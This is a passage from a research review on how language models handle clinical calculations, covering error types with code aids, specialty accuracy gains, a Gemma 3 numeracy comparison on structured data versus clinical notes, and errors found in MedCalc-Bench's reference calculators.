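| Misjudged clinical finding | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |

With both aids, formula errors fell by 78% and arithmetic errors by 83%, but misread values fell by only 21%. A language model classified the errors, so the counts are approximate. When three different models judged the answers produced without code, the share of wrong answers whose first error was in the arithmetic ranged from 7% to 32%.

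The gains also varied by medical specialty. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 90.4% in nephrology, from 65.6% to 90.2% in endocrinology, and from 90% to 95% in obstetrics and gynecology. MedRaC's overall accuracy across specialties works out to 78.5%, higher than any model achieved in the main results, so the specialty figures probably come from a different model or more lenient scoring.

Clinical pharmacology had the largest gain, from 2 of 40 cases (5.0%) to 26 (65.0%). These cases probably cover the test's two dose conversions, one between steroids and one between opioids. If so, they are the closest these experiments come to testing recall of dosing constants, and they suggest that the model lacked the constants or could not apply them. A single solved example was enough to reach 55%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on MedRaC.

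### Numbers already in the prompt

Even small models are good at finding a number in a patient's records but worse at using it. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, gave 17 models the same vital signs either as structured data or in the style of real clinical notes. The table shows percentage accuracy for two sizes of Gemma 3, first on structured data, then on notes.

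| Task | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Find one value | 100 / 92 | 100 / 95 |
| Calculate with values | 79 / 73 | 95 / 93 |
| Count readings that meet a condition | 42 / 31 | 60 / 49 |

The two models find single values almost equally well, but the smaller one is 16 points worse at calculating with structured data. Both do worse with notes than with structured data. Abbreviations and missing units caused most of the trouble in a follow-up test of the counting task. Nguyen and colleagues also found mistakes in 4 of 100 notes they checked, so faulty notes may account for some of the smaller drops.

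Putting a formula or dose in the prompt should therefore help a compressed model that has forgotten it, especially since pruned models also read answers from a prompt better than they recall them. It won't stop the model from choosing the wrong blood test or making an arithmetic slip. Having the model write and run code should prevent most of the arithmetic slips, if compression hasn't damaged its ability to write code. Both predictions are inferences, because neither Wang and colleagues nor Krohn-Grimberghe compared a model with its quantized copy.

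The reference answers must also be right. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in MedCalc-Bench's own calculators. One calculator, which converts opioid doses to the equivalent amount of morphine, multiplied the strength of fentanyl patches by 0.13 instead of the 2.4 in US guidance. A patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour would therefore count as 3.25 milligrams of morphine a day instead of 60.
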